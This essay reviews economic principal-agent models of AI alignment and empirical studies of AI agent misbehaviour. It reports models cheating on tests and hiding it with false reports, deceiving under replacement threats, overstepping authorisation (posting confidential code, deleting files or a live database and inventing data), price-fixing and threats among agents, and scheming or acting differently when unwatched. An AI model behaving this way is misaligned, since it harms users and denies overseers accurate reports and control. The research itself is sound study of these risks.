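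A two-feature example illustrates the theorem. Suppose the robot's objective includes feature x but omits feature y, and limited resources require x + y ≤ 0. The person's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). The robot starts at x = −1 and y = 1, where utility is about −3.1, and raises x by lowering y. Utility rises to its maximum of −2 when both are 0, but the robot keeps raising x. At x = 5 and y = −5, utility is about −148 and still falling.

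This is close to Part I of Christiano's essay, where proxies work for a while and then stop tracking what people want. It also answers Hanson in part, because the losses do overtake the gains. But the robot doesn't need to be particularly intelligent, only able to keep going, and nobody can change its objective or switch it off. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person do either, disaster was no longer guaranteed. A person who regularly updates the objective can keep gaining if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Holding constant the features the objective leaves out also prevents the loss, though this is hard when nobody has a full list of them.

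Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had already compared such objectives to incomplete contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). People who cannot foresee everything often sign a contract they expect to renegotiate, and updating a robot's objective serves the same purpose as renegotiating. Christiano feared that people would eventually lose the ability to make these updates. The model shows how much depends on whether they do, but gives no estimate of how likely that loss is.

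Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, started from a well-known economic model in which agents neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. They proved that an AI system will do the same if it responds partly to an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality. The proof shows that this causes a loss, but it doesn't show that the loss would be disastrous. In the basic model, a system with more resources puts more effort into every aspect, including the neglected ones, so the principal still benefits as the system becomes more capable.

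They also argue that the problem grows without limit as systems receive more tools, since the number of possible interactions between tools grows faster than anyone can test them. Their assumptions do imply that the share of aspects tested falls, but not that the harm grows, because in their model a system whose evaluation covered nothing would divide its effort exactly as the principal wanted.

Wang and Huang's "capability trap" comes closest to meeting Hanson's request. They conjecture, with only a partial analysis, that past some level of ability a system may find it worthwhile to spend resources making its work harder to evaluate, and that the principal may then lose as the system becomes more capable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar pressure. As automation becomes cheaper, the gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens, and agents pursue what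 people can measure to the detriment of what people intended.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a result about very capable agents that know how the world works and maximise a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. An agent that acts at random is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. But a highly capable agent with a badly specified objective can rearrange the world in ways nobody wanted. They count an outcome as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases.

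Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences, in bits, that an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V, W)

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. V is the safety threshold, and W is slightly above the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between events with probabilities V and W, a standard measure of how far apart they are. If almost every outcome is bad and any particular outcome is hard to achieve, the designer needs a vast amount of information.

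The amount of information required depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With V = 0.5, W = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a designer might have to describe millions or billions of them. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, so an agent that learned that one blackout was bad would still not know whether the next one was. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

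Despite these assumptions, this formal model meets much of Hanson's demand, since in it greater ability turns a harmless agent into a catastrophic one. It does not overturn Shah's point about rational principals. Marklund and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a suitable objective combined with the right limit on the agent's capability gives a better result than acting at random. A designer who understood the danger could therefore limit the agent and still benefit from it. The catastrophe requires a designer who misjudges how capable the agent is or who, like the child ruler with a better-advised neighbour, faces too much competition to limit it.

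## What historical cases and tests of AI agents show

### Armstrong's examples from politics

Economic models of agency rarely include an agent who overthrows the principal, though this has happened many times in political history. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) answered Hanson's example of the twelve-year-old ruler with three real monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve when Richard III, his uncle and official protector, took the throne from him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, had reigned for 36 days when his chief minister deposed him. The Empress Dowager Cixi, a former regent, put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest.

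Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that Hanson had looked only at settings where institutions are strong and punish the worst behaviour, and that some fraudsters escape even there. He thought Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals preventing AI systems from abusing their position. He doubted that people could count on this, but said the question needed separate study.

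The three cases show that an agent can take everything a principal has, which cannot happen if the agent only ever takes a fixed part of the value it produces. They show less about intelligence, because in two of them the agent's power mattered at least as much as any advantage in reasoning. Richard had soldiers and a claim to the throne, whether or not he was cleverer than other possible protectors. The Guangxu Emperor was already an adult, aged 27, when Cixi confined him.

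A commenter objected that Armstrong had chosen his cases from the failures. Adult rulers also lose their thrones to advisers, the commenter argued, so the useful comparison is whether child rulers lose theirs more often. If they do not, a gap in wisdom between principal and agent may matter little. Nobody in the discussion supplied the rates. The commenter also cautioned that the advisers in such a comparison are all about equally able, so it cannot show what happens when agents become far more capable than any human. Armstrong replied that he had discussed children only because Hanson had, and that he wanted an example of an agency problem that economists seldom list. Hanson similarly objected under his own post that a few historical failures are hardly evidence that smarter agents cause larger problems on average.

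Another commenter thought the average was the wrong thing to look at, because Christiano's worry was that at least one powerful AI system would turn dangerous. The commenter suggested that a business staffed by "ems", the computer emulations of human minds that Hanson has written about, might succeed more spectacularly than an ordinary one and also do more damage when it failed. If each of 1,000 powerful systems independently had a one in a thousand chance of a disastrous betrayal, the chance of at least one would be about 63%, even though the typical system served its principal well. A single betrayal threatens everyone only if it can do lasting damage, which again depends partly on the strength of institutions.

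Experimental evidence on how AI failures vary is limited. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency between attempts at the same task, rather than from mistakes it makes every time. The inconsistent share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting, but the effect of model size differed between experiments. Because that share can grow while total errors shrink, the result does not establish that more capable agents fail more disastrously.

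### Contract enforceability

Carlier and Davidson took up Armstrong's objection in their 2020 survey. They agreed that most agency models assume that courts or other institutions will enforce contracts. They found this implausible if AI becomes too powerful for people and their institutions to punish, for instance after a very fast takeoff. They found it more plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems help to enforce contracts. They also argued that people would soon stop using AI systems that they could not hold to an agreement, so contracts should be enforceable for most of the systems still in use.

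This last argument works for agents that break their agreements early and openly. It works less well for the influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's essay, because users would have no reason to give those systems up until society already depended on them.

Hanson replied to the same objection under his own post. He wrote that plenty of the agency literature does not rely on enforceable contracts and accepts that norms matter, and that lawyers, sociologists and political scientists use it as well as economists. He also granted that it usually does not model norms and laws. Another commenter pointed out that a model can depend on institutions it leaves out. For example, a model of a sales bonus may have no variable for the courts, but it predicts well only if something stops the salesperson from stealing the company's money.

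Hanson is right that economists study agreements without courts. In these agreements, called relational contracts, each side keeps its promises because it expects to gain more from future dealings than from cheating once. But in these models, an agent that can take what it wants has little reason to keep cooperating, and Christiano predicted that AI systems would eventually be in that position. The literature therefore covers more than Armstrong suggested, but it doesn't make his worry unlikely.

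### An early experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, tested how language models behave when the interests they serve conflict. They told a model to act as a shopping assistant in its customer's best interests. The model also represented the oil company Shell, and they described it as deeply committed to Shell's profits and sceptical about climate change. The customer had $50,000 and strongly preferred an electric car. The model could buy a Tesla for $40,000 or a petrol Porsche for $50,000, and had to explain its choice.

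Phelps and Ranson varied who would supposedly read the explanation: the customer, the company, both or neither. They ran each condition 30 times at each of two randomness settings. GPT-4 bought the Porsche in 233 of 240 runs. GPT-3.5 bought it in about two-thirds of the usable runs when the company would see the explanation, but bought the Tesla in 90 of 92 when the company would not.

In a control experiment, the assistant represented OpenAI and its ethical guidelines, and the customer wanted a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. Both models always chose the comedy.

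Phelps and Ranson concluded that both models override their principals' wishes. But the Shell experiment gave the model two principals with opposite interests and described the company's interests in much more detail, so GPT-4's behaviour could equally count as loyalty to the company. Phelps and Ranson also suggested that GPT-3.5's sensitivity to who was informed could make it safer, because transparency rules might then influence it. But such a model may also behave differently when nobody is looking, which is a problem for anyone who relies on monitoring.

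### Whether misbehaviour rises with capability

Larger studies from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether more capable models misbehave more. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and stop if the tests were flawed, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, cheated on 76% of tasks when one expected answer was wrong and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Letting models hand a task back to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with two contradictory tests from 54% to 9%.

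In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues looked for cheating among 3,810 successful attempts at existing tests. On one set of programming tasks, they confirmed cheating on 24% of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had passed, 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, and 11% for the next version, Fable 5.1. The models most often cheated by finding the reference solution in the code's stored history. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to the code history or the internet, so different opportunities to cheat may explain part of these changes. Still, the falls suggest that more capable models do not necessarily cheat more.

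Stronger models appeared to cheat less in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), unlike in ImpossibleBench. Agents were asked to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but weaker models fell further behind on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of cheating, and one agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an honest agent that writes poor software would also show a gap, so stronger models probably have smaller gaps partly because they write better software.

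*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of deception, separates the two better. It used 1,532 pairs of tasks and made sure that the agent had the relevant facts. One version in each pair was neutral, and the other added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a bonus, a threat of replacement or a system that relied on the agent's own report. Across nine models, these additions raised the rate of deception by about 42 percentage points on average. The table shows the rates with the additions for a smaller and a larger model from each of two developers.

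| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Programming | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smaller) | 67% | 28% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 (larger) | 36% | 64% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (smaller) | 78% | 44% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (larger) | 81% | 22% | 99% |

In programming, the larger Claude model deceived far more often than the smaller one, while the larger DeepSeek model deceived half as often as the smaller one. Across all nine models, Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally deceived less when using tools and slightly more when programming. Deception was rarest in software engineering, at 37%, compared with 74% in medicine, and the researchers suspected this was because software work is easy to check. That explanation fits agency theory, in which agents misbehave more when principals cannot observe their actions.

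Agents can also do more than their principals authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases. In one, a user asks an agent to look up a programming error on a forum, and the agent posts the user's confidential code there. Four models overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Setups that completed more tasks did not overstep less, and letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference (19.3% and 19.1%). Three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks, so the study covers too narrow a range of ability to show whether overstepping changes with ability.

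Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. About 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices, although nobody had told the agents to behave this way. A model's rank by profit did not predict how often it misbehaved, and stronger models did not single out weaker ones. The agents mostly wronged their competitors, though. A price-fixing agent may make its own principal richer, so such behaviour can be harmful without being an agency failure.

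On this evidence, misbehaviour neither rises nor falls steadily with capability. Training, instructions and how easily the work can be checked all seem to matter, and they differ between models and tasks. This is consistent with Hanson's statement that smarter agents are not known to be more troublesome, all else equal. It gives less support to his suspicion that smarter agents are better for their principals. Christiano feared a situation in which AI greatly exceeds the best human experts at everything, and none of these models did.

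### Why these tests do not measure agency rents

The models in these experiments received no pay and kept nothing after a run, so they could not collect agency rents. When a model cheats on a programming test, its developer may get a misleading score, but the model accumulates no wealth or power. The vending agents' profits disappeared when the simulation ended. The tests therefore cannot show whether AI systems would grow rich on rents, as Christiano expected them to.

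The tests also do not measure how much the principal loses, only how often agents misbehave. Suppose one agent ruins 40% of jobs worth 100 each, and a more capable agent ruins 10% of jobs worth 1,000. The average loss per job rises from 40 to 100, but the principal's average return rises from 60 to 900. Losses can therefore grow even as agents misbehave less often, and the principal can still be much better off. To test Hanson's claim, researchers would have to compare what real agents deliver with what perfectly faithful agents would deliver as the value of the work increases.

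*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies agency theory directly to systems where a supervising AI gives tasks to other AI agents and combines their answers. The supervisor cannot see everything the agents have read or how they reached their results. If the agents' goals differ from its own, the supervisor faces the same agency problem that an employer has with employees.

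Some researchers use principal-agent theory to analyse scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its principal does not share. A system that misbehaves now and hides it is an example of moral hazard, or hidden action. A system that pretends to be trustworthy until people give it more freedom is an example of adverse selection, or hidden information. Christiano's influence-seeking systems fit the second description well. Economists' remedies for both problems include better monitoring, screening before hiring and rewards for good results.

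Bonuses carry over to AI less easily than monitoring and screening do, because it is less clear how to offer an AI system a reward. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a contract is ill-defined for AI agents, and suggest treating a system's public release as the nearest equivalent. They also argue that developers train these systems to pursue objectives, so the assumption that agents maximise something may suit AI better than people. But a training score differs from a wage because it changes how a system behaves instead of giving an existing agent something it already wants.

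### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson also argued in his 2019 post that even unusually severe AI agency problems would not justify trying to solve them so far ahead, before anyone knew their details. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries.

Hanson's general reasons for waiting were that people will know more about the problem later and that resources saved now can grow in the meantime. He compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. In his experience, useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. He still wanted a few people to keep trying, so that someone could tell when such work had become worthwhile.

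Hanson accepted that a foom would justify early work, because it might leave no time to react. But he thought a foom was unlikely, and expected visible signs of trouble before it was too late. He told AI Impacts that Christiano's essay gave a reason to think the consequences might be bad, but not a reason to start work early. He also feared that years of public warnings would lead people to ignore the problem by the time it became serious.

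In 2022 Hanson again argued for waiting. He compared fears about AI to older fears about immigration and about letting young people question inherited traditions, and thought the AI fears were mostly about change in general. In an undated answer to The Blaze, he estimated that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most thinking, would arrive around 2150. Impressive demonstrations had led him to leave his physics studies for AI research in 1983, and he wrote that similar ones had appeared in every decade since 1950.

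These dates look much too late given how capable AI agents are in 2026. Even if they are right, his case for waiting has a problem, because agency problems begin when people delegate, and people can delegate long before AI matches them at everything. By late 2026, people were letting agents edit files, run programs and act through their accounts. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by a user of the programming platform Replit that an agent had deleted a live database without permission and invented data to hide its failures.

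Agents can also overstep when given ordinary requests. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran programming agents about 7,500 times on harmless tasks. Some deleted unrelated files or changed settings the user had never mentioned. In paired tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, overstepped 17.1% of the time when its instructions didn't spell out what it was authorised to do, and never when they did. Users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone, so this is the problem of incomplete contracts in practice. Consulting the user may help. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the others, although the study did not show that asking caused the difference.

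By Hanson's own standard, it is now time to do this work. He was also right that much of it needs concrete systems, since nobody could have run these tests in 2019. But some earlier work proved useful. In 2017 Christiano and several co-authors published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, and OpenAI later used this approach to train the models behind ChatGPT. Hanson could reply that they developed it on working systems, which learned to play video games and control simulated robots.
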